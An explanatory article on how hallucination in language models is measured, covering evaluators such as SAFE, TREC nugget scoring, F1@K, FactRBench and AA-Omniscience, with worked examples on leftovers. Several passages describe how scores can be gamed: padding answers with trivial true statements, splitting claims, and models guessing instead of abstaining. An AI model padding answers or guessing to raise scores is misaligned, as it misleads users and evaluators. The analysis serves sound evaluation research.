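Changing the source can affect the unsupported count more than the supported one. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to write more factual long answers, replaced SAFE's Google Search with Wikipedia to save money. Its counts had a correlation with SAFE's of 0.93 for supported statements and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The researchers considered the effect very small. However, the correlation could be high even if Wikipedia consistently left more statements unsupported, so these figures justify using the counts to compare answers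 more than to report a rate.

Evaluators can also disagree about how closely a statement has to match the same evidence. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) requires names and dates to match the retrieved text exactly and counts a partly supported statement as hallucinated. On 100 test items built around typical faults, its faithfulness score averaged 0.40, compared with 0.52 from RAGAS, an older and more lenient tool.

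### A tolerant score beside a strict one

One way to handle unsupported detail is to publish two scores, one that allows it and one that doesn't. *S-EMBER* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 9,448 questions about videos filmed with smart glasses. A typical question is where the wearer last had their keys. Each question has three reference answers of different lengths, and a judge model compares the tested model's answer with all three.

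The tolerant score counts an answer as correct if its main content matches a reference and nothing in it contradicts the known facts. The strict score also requires that the answer add no detail missing from all three references. Here are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Tolerant | Strict | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.8% | 42.9% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 23.8% | 14.2 |
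| Qwen3VL 32B | 30.3% | 24.3% | 6.0 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 25.7% | 25.5% | 0.2 |

More than a third of GPT-5.4's correct answers contained unsupported detail, while InternVL3.5's almost never did. GPT-5.4 is well ahead of InternVL3.5 on the tolerant score but slightly behind on the strict score. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because GPT-5.4 could take only 50 images per question and the open models took 128. The reversal still shows how much a ranking can depend on how unsupported detail is scored.

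Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's true accuracy lies between the two scores. That is reasonable if true accuracy means the share of answers that are correct and contain nothing false, since some unsupported details will be true. The suggestion also assumes that the judge follows the definitions, but the judge's instructions are more lenient than the strict definition. They allow plausible elaboration, so if the reference mentions a blue car, a judge may accept that the car was "parked on the street". However, the judge is also told to flag "on the left side" as an unsupported addition. The strict scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be under the written definition.

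### Leaderboards based on summaries

The best-known public rankings of hallucination use summaries, where the evidence is the article itself. Vectara, which sells information retrieval tools, has run one since 2023. A model is told to summarise an article without using outside knowledge. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

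The published rate is the share of summaries that fail, not the share of statements. If each statement had a 1% chance of being unsupported, and one unsupported statement were enough to fail a summary, about 10% of summaries with 10 statements would fail, and about 18% of those with 20. A model that writes longer summaries could therefore rank lower without making more errors per statement. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps readers spot this. It also reports how often each model produced a summary, because refusals don't count towards the rate.

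Vectara replaced its test articles in late 2025 because the top models had become hard to tell apart. The collection grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, some of them much longer, and now includes law, medicine and technical manuals. Rates rose as a result. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%.

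The top 15 models in Stanford HAI's 2026 report have rates of 1.8% to 5.4%, and they include small models such as Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B. Summarising an article faithfully evidently doesn't require the most capable model, and the test penalises background from outside the article even when it is true. The report compares these rates with 1.3–2.9% a year earlier and notes that the models are different. The articles are also harder, which matters at least as much, so the increase isn't evidence that models have become less faithful. The report also says the articles come from a well-known collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, which doesn't match Vectara's description of its new collection.

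Vectara's researchers pointed to weaknesses in automatic detectors before the company replaced its articles. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), they introduced a second leaderboard in which a language model judges each output using examples labelled by people. This leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

### Padding and splitting

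A rate per statement is easy to lower without removing any errors. The leftovers answer has 3 false statements out of 12. If the model added 12 trivial truths, such as "A refrigerator is an appliance", the share of false statements would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The share would also fall, to 3 in 21, or 0.14, if the evaluator split each of the nine true statements in two and left the false ones whole, even though the text hadn't changed.

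Song and colleagues found this kind of splitting in SAFE's output. SAFE split the claim that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four statements: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the evidence confirmed only that it is a Napoleonic museum, the whole claim would be unsupported and score 0. After splitting, it would score 0.5 because the first two statements are supported. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number", which any model could get right.

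These examples come from how the evaluator works, not from models that had learned to exploit it. But researchers use such scores to compare training methods, so the incentive to exploit it is real. The prompts in the *FactAlign* tests even asked for as many details and examples as possible. A training method that taught a model to add easy facts could look like progress. VeriScore's combined score doesn't prevent this, because it also rewards a model for reaching a target number of supported statements, and easy ones count.

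The existing methods would each treat the 12 trivial additions differently. FActScore's annotators could mark them irrelevant, but they would stay in the denominator, so precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.38. SAFE's relevance check could remove them and leave precision at 0.75. VeriScore would probably keep them, since they describe states that a search can verify, and precision would rise to 0.88. None of these rules deals with a trivial statement that is on topic, such as "People can store leftovers in a refrigerator".

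Splitting is easier to limit. Evaluators could count a fact and its qualifiers as one item, as TriQua does, so that each detail would not earn separate credit. They could also merge statements that overlap. A simple safeguard against padding is to publish the number of unsupported statements per answer beside the rate. The padded leftovers answer would still have three false statements. This count is biased against long answers, even useful ones, because they have more chances to be wrong, so readers also need to know how many statements each answer contained.

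## Measuring what a long answer leaves out

A model can avoid unsupported statements by writing very little. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English was the most widely spoken language but that the country had no official one. The evidence supported every statement, so factual precision was 100%. But the answer gave none of the reasons, such as the worry that an official language would exclude immigrants, so its recall was only 34%.

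To calculate that figure, Liu and colleagues needed a list of the facts that a good answer should contain. Nobody has a complete list for an open question. Purdue Extension's tips supplied ten facts about leftovers, but another adviser might add a tip about packed lunches or drop the one about labels. Measuring precision doesn't require such a list, because the statements to check come from the answer. To measure recall, evaluators have asked people or models to write the list, replaced it with a target number of facts, or built it from other answers and retrieved documents.

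### Nuggets and the length of an answer

The oldest of these methods comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot study for the 2003 conference in which eight systems answered 25 questions such as "What is mold?". For each question, an assessor read all the responses and a definition by the question's author, then listed the "nuggets", which are facts that a response either clearly contains or clearly doesn't. The assessor marked as vital the nuggets that any good definition must include, then looked for each nugget in each response. Recall counted only the vital ones.

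The list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had six nuggets. The three vital ones were his acting, his accident and his treatment. One response contained the first two and a non-vital nugget about his activism, so its recall was 2/3.

Voorhees also wanted to measure precision, because a system that returned its entire document collection would have perfect recall. But assessors in an earlier trial had found it unworkable to list every fact in a response. The Reeve response, for example, included the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could count as one fact or several. Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget in a response, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision P was 1 for a response within its allowance and allowance ÷ length for a longer one. The final score combined P with recall R, treating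 recall as five times as important:

F = 26 × P × R ÷ (25 × P + R)

The Reeve response has about 170 characters and an allowance of 300, so P is 1 and F is 0.68. Padding it to 600 characters would halve P but lower F only to 0.66. The penalty was the same whether the padding was true or false, and a false statement that fitted within the allowance carried no penalty.

When a second assessor judged the same responses, only two systems with very similar scores changed places. Changing the weight on recall affected the rankings more. System G, whose responses averaged 165 characters, ranked fourth with the original weight but first when length counted for more. The full 2003 evaluation also included definition questions, which it scored separately from factoid and list questions, according to NIST's *Proceedings*.

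### Nuggets in the 2024 and 2025 tracks

TREC returned to nuggets in 2024 to test systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 301 queries from Bing's search logs. A 400-word limit on answers replaced the length penalty. GPT-4o drafted up to 20 nuggets per query from relevant documents and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". For some queries, NIST assessors edited a draft list and chose the labels themselves. A judge then decided whether the answer covered each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

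The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer covers fully, with no credit for partial coverage. A secondary score gives half credit for partial coverage and counts each "okay" nugget half as much as a vital one.

The score depends heavily on who writes the list and who applies it. For a query about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, GPT-4o judged that the sample answer fully covered 4 of the 9 vital nuggets on its own list, for a score of 0.44. Using a list they had edited, an assessor gave the same answer 1 out of 6, or 0.17. Part of the gap comes from the choice of vital facts, but GPT-4o and the assessor also labeled the same fact differently. Both lists included the nugget that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. GPT-4o marked it as covered, since the answer mentions transport to the coast. The assessor did not, perhaps because the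 answer doesn't mention forts.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that assessors took about 2.5 hours per query to write a list of nuggets by hand and about one hour to edit a draft. It compares fully automatic scores with human ones using Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Over the whole test, the automatic ranking of systems had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from edited lists and 0.73 with the one from handwritten lists. For individual queries, the average was only 0.36 to 0.54. Automatic nuggets can therefore help decide which system is better overall, but they are a poor guide to what is wrong with a particular answer.

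None of these scores counts errors, and Pradeep and colleagues say that they don't consider hallucinations. The judge has no label for contradiction, so an answer that denies a nugget scores the same as one that omits it.

The 2025 test used 105 longer questions. One was about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and the business side. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers divided each question into smaller topics. A topic counts as covered if the answer fully states at least one of its nuggets. On the 22 questions that assessors judged by hand, the best system covered 70% of the topics but only 39% of the vital nuggets, the facts that assessors considered essential. When a model judged the answers against the same lists of nuggets, that system's score for vital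 nuggets rose to 48%, so scores from different judges aren't directly comparable.

The track checks for unsupported content separately. Assessors compare each sentence with the first document it cites and give 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation. The average is 0.75 over the two citations and 0.5 over the three sentences. The track calls the second figure "weighted recall", but it is closer to factual precision because it measures support for the sentences in the answer, not how many facts are missing. It also tests citation, since a true sentence without a source scores 0.

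### A target number of facts

F1@K needs no list. The evaluator instead chooses a number K of supported statements that an answer should contain. The measure was introduced with SAFE in 2024, and Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, use it to test a method for correcting errors in long answers. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported statements, then:

- precision = S ÷ (S + N)
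- recall at K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0

The last line is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. After the outside check, the leftovers answer from the first section had 9 supported statements and 3 unsupported ones. Here is how it compares with an invented longer answer at two values of K:

| Answer | Precision | F1@10 | F1@30 |
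|---|---|---|---|
| 9 supported, 3 unsupported | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 30 supported, 20 unsupported | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The shorter answer wins when K is 10. When K is 30 the longer one wins easily, despite its 20 unsupported statements.

When K is high, adding mostly unsupported text can raise the score. As long as S is no greater than K, F1@K equals 2S ÷ (S + N + K), so extra text raises the score whenever the supported share of that text is more than half the current score. The leftovers answer scores 0.43 at K = 30, so the supported share only has to exceed about 0.21. Adding 3 supported and 7 unsupported statements would raise F1@30 to 0.46, even though precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.55.

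Liu and colleagues object that a fixed K is the same for every question. If three facts are enough to answer whether thawed meat can be refrozen, a complete answer with no errors would score only 0.18 at K = 30. For a complicated question, an answer could contain K true facts and still omit most of what matters. Recall at K also depends only on how many true facts the answer contains. Any ten true statements about leftovers would give full recall at K = 10, even if none of them mentioned a safe temperature.

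Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set K to the median number of statements in the answers, which adjusts the target to the usual length of an answer. But *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) points out that this median depends on how the models in the group behave. The same leftovers answer would score 0.82 in a group with a median of 10 and 0.43 in a group with a median of 30, only because the other models in the second group wrote more.

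### Reference facts from other answers

Liu and colleagues instead built a separate list for each of the 1,096 questions in their benchmark, FactRBench. They took 649 prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots and 447 questions from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics. They left out requests such as one for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, because so many answers would be acceptable that no list could be complete. FactRBench therefore excludes some of the most open-ended questions, for which recall is hardest to define.

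For the chatbot prompts, four models wrote answers: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. Liu and colleagues extracted the statements, checked them against search results and kept the supported ones, about 71 per answer. For the Reddit questions, the facts came from popular human replies, with an average of 2.83 replies per question. The researchers then tested 12 models, including these six:

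| Model | Helped write the lists | Chatbot prompts: precision / recall | Reddit questions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 85.1% / 77.1% | 80.7% / 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | yes | 85.5% / 70.7% | 79.5% / 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 78.8% / 68.4% | 73.2% / 13.8% |
| Mistral 123B | no | 85.2% / 67.3% | 77.9% / 16.6% |
| Mistral 24B | no | 83.6% / 61.5% | 75.5% / 17.5% |
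| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 68.3% / 54.3% | 55.4% / 12.7% |

Larger models generally had higher precision and recall than smaller ones from the same family. However, the open model with the highest overall precision, Qwen2.5 32B, covered fewer reference facts than Mistral 123B.

Liu and colleagues warn that recall may be inflated for models that helped write the lists. GPT-4o's recall is almost 16 points above Mistral 24B's on the chatbot prompts but 1 point below it on the Reddit questions. Such inflation can't fully explain the high recall on chatbot prompts, because the Mistral models did not contribute and their recall was also far higher there than on Reddit. Language models apparently choose facts that other language models also choose, so recall against a list compiled from their answers partly measures how typical an answer is. The list will also omit anything that all four models overlooked.

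The human lists have a different weakness. A good reply on a history forum may include digressions and colourful details, each of which becomes a reference fact with the same weight as the main point. A recall of 17% therefore doesn't mean the model left out 83% of what the reader needed.

### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues try to separate main points from details. They retrieve documents for each question, extract facts from them and merge duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is. After converting each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, they define:

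- importance = α × relevance + β × salience
- weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all reference facts

The values of α and β determine how much each rating counts. If both are 1, a fact with two ratings of 5 has an importance of 2, and one with two ratings of 1 has an importance of 0.

Suppose the reheating temperature gets 5 for both relevance and salience, the advice on labels gets 3 and 2, and the other eight facts about leftovers get 4 for both. The temperature then has an importance of 2, the advice on labels 0.75, and each of the other facts 1.5, for a total of 14.75. An answer that omits only the labels has a weighted recall of 0.95, while one that omits only the temperature has 0.86. Ordinary recall is 0.9 for both. The difference in weighted recall is small, considering that omitting the temperature could make someone ill.

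Jafari and colleagues tested six models, all small or from earlier generations, on 183 biographies and 200 prompts from each of two collections, LongFact and LongForm. To test the effect of importance, they compared recall on the top-ranked fact, the top five and the full list. The models covered a few of the most important facts fairly well but were less reliable on the full list. For the top fact, ranking by relevance alone often lowered recall, while ranking by salience alone gave about the same recall as combining the two. This suggests that models tend to mention the most prominent fact even when they omit others that the question calls for. On the full list, relevance mattered more.

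When all facts were weighted equally, recall on the full lists was only 3–11% for biographies and 4–9% for LongForm. This may be partly because the instructions for extracting facts favored "new insights or something unusual" over general statements. A sensible short biography would leave out many such facts. Precision for biographies was 6–14%, far below the 58% that human annotators found for ChatGPT in the FActScore study. Most of the shortfall came from statements that the retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted, so much of it may be due to limited evidence.

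Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

### What longer answers gain and lose

A longer answer has room for more reference facts, but also for more errors. In the 2024 TREC results, coverage of vital nuggets generally rose with length, although answers of the same length varied widely. Jafari and colleagues measured both sides by dividing the average number of statements in a model's answers by the average number of reference facts. The figures for LongFact, where the average list had 7.4 facts, show how this ratio relates to precision and recall:

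| Model | Statements per reference fact | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 statements per answer, compared with about 38 for GPT-4o mini. Its recall was only 1.8 points higher, while its precision was 10 points lower. Multiplying the average number of statements by average precision gives roughly 17 supported statements for Gemini and 15 for GPT-4o mini, so Gemini wrote over 20 more statements per answer but only about two more that the evidence supported.

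Length doesn't explain the other differences. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B wrote about the same amount, but GPT-4o mini covered considerably more of the reference facts. For biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest precision and the highest recall, even though its answers were among the longest. These comparisons are between models that also differ in factual knowledge. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to ask the same model for answers of several lengths.

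### Useless answers and dangerous ones

Adding recall to an error count penalizes answers that say too little. The one-sentence answer about the freezer has no errors, but its recall against Purdue Extension's list is only 0.1.

Recall can't show whether a fuller answer is safe to follow. An answer that stated all ten reference facts correctly would have a recall of 1 even if it also gave the unsafe advice to reheat food in a slow cooker. Weighting the facts by importance wouldn't help, because none of them is about slow cookers.

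## Short answers: correct, wrong or declined

A question with a single right answer avoids the problem of incomplete lists because it requires only one fact. If a user asks how hot leftovers should be after reheating, a model can give the right temperature, give a wrong one or reply "I don't know". Researchers call the last reply an abstention. It omits the fact but makes the omission clear, so the user knows to look up the temperature.

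*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA and set out the usual way of grading short-answer factual tests. Each reply counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Most question-answering tests report only accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A guess may then earn credit, but "I don't know" never does, so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains when unsure. Grading abstentions separately lets evaluators distinguish between these models. SimpleQA also has an F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are correct.

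### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth grade for answers that are almost right. The test, also called AA-Omniscience, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics.

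An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other well-recognised sources, then filtered and revised them, and people checked the results. The system made vague questions more specific, for example by narrowing "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many possible answers, to a Privy Council case from 2020. It also dropped questions that tested knowledge of a particular source rather than the subject, such as one about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

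Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the test difficult. A low score therefore partly reflects the design and is a poor guide to how often a model gets everyday questions wrong. They also acknowledge that all the questions are in English, that many of the sources are American or British, and that the wording may favor GPT-5 and related models because GPT-5 wrote it.

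The models get no documents or search tools. The instructions ask for only the answer, and say that a model should say so if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This makes it fairer to penalize a model for guessing wrong. However, the instructions don't specify how sure a model should be before it answers, so each model in effect sets its own threshold.

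A second model then grades each reply. For the launch this was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than three alternatives, including GPT-5. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The paper gives an example of each grade:

| Grade | Reply |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partly correct | 25 |
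| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The model says it isn't certain of the exact value |

The grading instructions are evidently based on SimpleQA's, since one of their example questions is about the height of Jason Wei, SimpleQA's first author. They are strict about some borderline cases. Version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect if the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library. They are inconsistent about others. When the reference answer is 100 million, "100.2 million" is correct, but when it is 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partly correct, although both replies add a decimal place.

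In another example, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This hedged reply counts as not attempted even though Ginet is correct, so the model gets no credit for naming him. It also would not have been penalized if both names had been wrong.

Jackson and colleagues ran each model on the full set of questions only once. They consider this enough because ten repeat runs with a sample of models produced almost identical overall scores.

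### What to divide the wrong answers by

Once a judge has graded every reply, an evaluator can divide the number of wrong answers by all questions, by the questions the model attempted, or by the questions it failed to answer correctly. Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted replies. Then:

- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- wrong share = i ÷ (c + p + i + a)
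- error rate on attempts = i ÷ (c + p + i)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

AA-Omniscience reports accuracy and the hallucination rate, along with a net score, which is accuracy minus the wrong share.

The wrong share is the risk that a user who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The error rate on attempts matters more to someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a false answer instead of declining or coming close.

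The published figures are enough to recover the wrong share, because the hallucination rate covers exactly the questions that accuracy leaves out:

wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 (high), the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Its wrong share was therefore 0.81 × 0.61, or about 49%. The table gives the same calculation for three other models. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the error rate on attempts leaves out partly correct answers.

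| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share | Error rate on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models but the highest error rate on the questions it attempted. About 42% of its answers were correct, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. Rounding in the published figures could account for most of that gap, so the two are best treated as equal. Haiku's hallucination rate is about a third of GPT-5's, but the answers it gives are no more likely to be correct.

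Haiku's advantage came from answering far less often. On 1,000 of these questions, GPT-5 would give about 390 right answers and 494 wrong ones, while Haiku would give about 160 right and 218 wrong. Haiku would therefore give about 276 fewer wrong answers, but also about 230 fewer right ones. That could be a good tradeoff for a model that can pass the questions it declines to a search tool, which is the use Jackson and colleagues suggest for it. It is a poor tradeoff for somebody who can easily check each answer.

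Partly correct answers change these figures only slightly. Jackson and colleagues report that one unnamed model attempted 42% of the questions and the next lowest attempted 65%. Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to about 38% of the questions, so the unnamed model is almost certainly Haiku, which would make another 4% of its answers partly correct. Counting those as attempts lowers the share of Haiku's attempts that were fully correct from 42% to 38%. GPT-5's share would be at least 39% even if every reply that was neither right nor wrong was partly correct.

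Descriptions of the hallucination rate often get the denominator wrong or leave something out. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, yet reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for the same model. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which means it answered about 40% of all questions wrong. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), leaves partly correct answers out of its short definition. It also gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, though using the higher figure would raise the share of all questions Haiku answered wrong by less than 2 points.

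### Why learning more can raise the hallucination rate

When the error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model failed to answer correctly, it can rise because the model has learned more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its error rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If further training teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 10 out of 30, or about 33%.

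| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Declined | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong share | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate on attempts | 17% | 13% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 33% |

The model gives the same 10 wrong answers as before, and a larger share of its answers are right, but its hallucination rate has gone up by 13 points. Replacing even one abstention with a correct answer would raise the rate, from 10 in 50 to 10 in 49, because the denominator shrinks while the number of wrong answers stays the same.

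The rate also gives slightly more credit for declining a question than for answering it correctly. If the original model replaced one of its 10 wrong answers with "I don't know", the rate would fall from 20% to 18%, compared with 18.4% if it gave the right answer instead.

A similar effect may explain some reported increases. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The article attributes the higher hallucination rate to Opus 5 answering more often when it is uncertain. That may be true, but greater knowledge would also have raised the rate.

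The excerpted figures don't include either model's accuracy, but an assumed value shows how large the effect could be. If Opus 4.8 answered half the questions correctly, and the 7 points refer to the net score, Opus 5 answered about 59% correctly. The wrong share would have risen only from 18% to 20%, and the error rate on attempts would have fallen by about a point. Even if the wrong share had stayed at 18%, the hallucination rate would have risen from 36% to 44%, so more than half the increase would come from the smaller denominator.

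The hallucination rate is still useful for measuring what a model does when it lacks the right answer, and it makes sense to exclude the questions it got right for that purpose. But those questions differ between models, so two models' rates are based on different sets of questions. GPT-5's rate at launch covers the 61% of questions it did not answer correctly, while Haiku's covers 84%, which probably include many easier ones that GPT-5 answered correctly.

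Partly correct answers also lower the hallucination rate, because they count in the denominator but not the numerator. A model that replies "25" to the question about coal coke lowers its rate as much as it would by declining. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In the summer of 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A rate that low could belong to a model that knows a great deal and recognises its limits or to one that hardly ever answers, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.

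### What the launch results showed about knowledge and restraint

Only three of the 36 models at launch gave more right answers than wrong ones: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8 out of 100. Its accuracy was slightly below that of Grok 4 and GPT-5, but it gave fewer wrong answers than either.

Among models with published sizes, larger ones were generally more accurate, but Jackson and colleagues found no such pattern in the hallucination rate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked below newer models on most general tests, but its hallucination rate of 51% was low enough to give it a better net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family. Training evidently affects how readily a model guesses, independently of how many facts it can recall.

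The best model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net scores in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science and mathematics. Someone who chose a model for medical questions from the overall ranking would therefore have missed the one with the best net score in health.

### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test on 27 October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy and no longer separated the models, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones and added new ones. It also dropped the 600 questions it had published with the original version, which developers could have used in training. The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, on 42 topics.

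Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median change was only 0.6, so a minority of models must have lost considerably more. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. It had also already changed the grading model in August 2026, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna. It reported only small effects on its wider index of model performance, which includes several other tests.

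Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed these leaders shortly after the October launch. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
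| Hallucination rate, lowest first | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Since the original launch, the best accuracy has risen from 39% to 68% and the best net score from 4.8 to 54, even though the newer scores are on a set of questions that is slightly harder for most models.

The most accurate model and the one with the best net score reach their results differently. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68 and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. The same kind of calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, starting from its net score and hallucination rate, gives an accuracy of about 59%. These are the results for both, with the calculated figures rounded:

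| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 59% (calculated) |
| Wrong share | 22% (calculated) | 5% (calculated) |
| Error rate on attempts | 24% (calculated) | 7% (calculated) |
| Hallucination rate | 69% (calculated) | 11% |

Carbon makes fewer errors than Fable 5.1 on all three measures, so the choice of denominator doesn't matter in this comparison. It gives about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about 9 fewer right ones. It is right about 93% of the time when it answers, so it must mostly decline questions that it would have got wrong or couldn't have answered usefully.

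The choice of measure matters a lot when comparing Fable 5.1 with Claude 4.5 Haiku's results from 2025. Both models gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions in their versions of the test, but Fable 5.1 got 68% right and Haiku only 16%. The hallucination rate is 69% for Fable 5.1 and 26% for Haiku, which makes the newer model look much worse even though its answers are far more likely to be true. A model with both a high hallucination rate and high accuracy may still be guessing on the few questions it can't answer.

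Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% should be read with similar care. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it can't be above 46, and with so few wrong answers, its accuracy must be below 50%. Argon is extremely cautious, but it answers fewer questions correctly than Carbon does.

The Claude models at the top of the list have a "default fallback", which means that another model can respond to some questions in their place. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 responded to 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. Some of the mistakes and abstentions attributed to Fable 5 may therefore be Opus 4.8's.

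### Confident fabrications and hedged mistakes

AA-Omniscience counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, even if the model expresses some doubt, unless the model says outright that it doesn't know. HalluScore, Alansari and Luqman's test of 827 questions in Arabic, counts a false or fabricated claim as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact. Its broader error category also includes wrong answers that express uncertainty and responses of "I don't know".

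Under their rules for annotators, a cautious answer is not a hallucination, but a false claim introduced with words such as "many people believe" is, presumably because the phrase makes the claim sound more credible without expressing doubt about it. An answer that misreads the question counts as a separate type, a faithfulness hallucination.

The two tests would often agree about a reply, but not always. Applied to the question about reheating leftovers, their written rules would probably give these results:

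| Reply | AA-Omniscience | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|
| "140°F" | incorrect | hallucination |
| "Probably 140°F, but I'm not sure" | incorrect | error, not hallucination |
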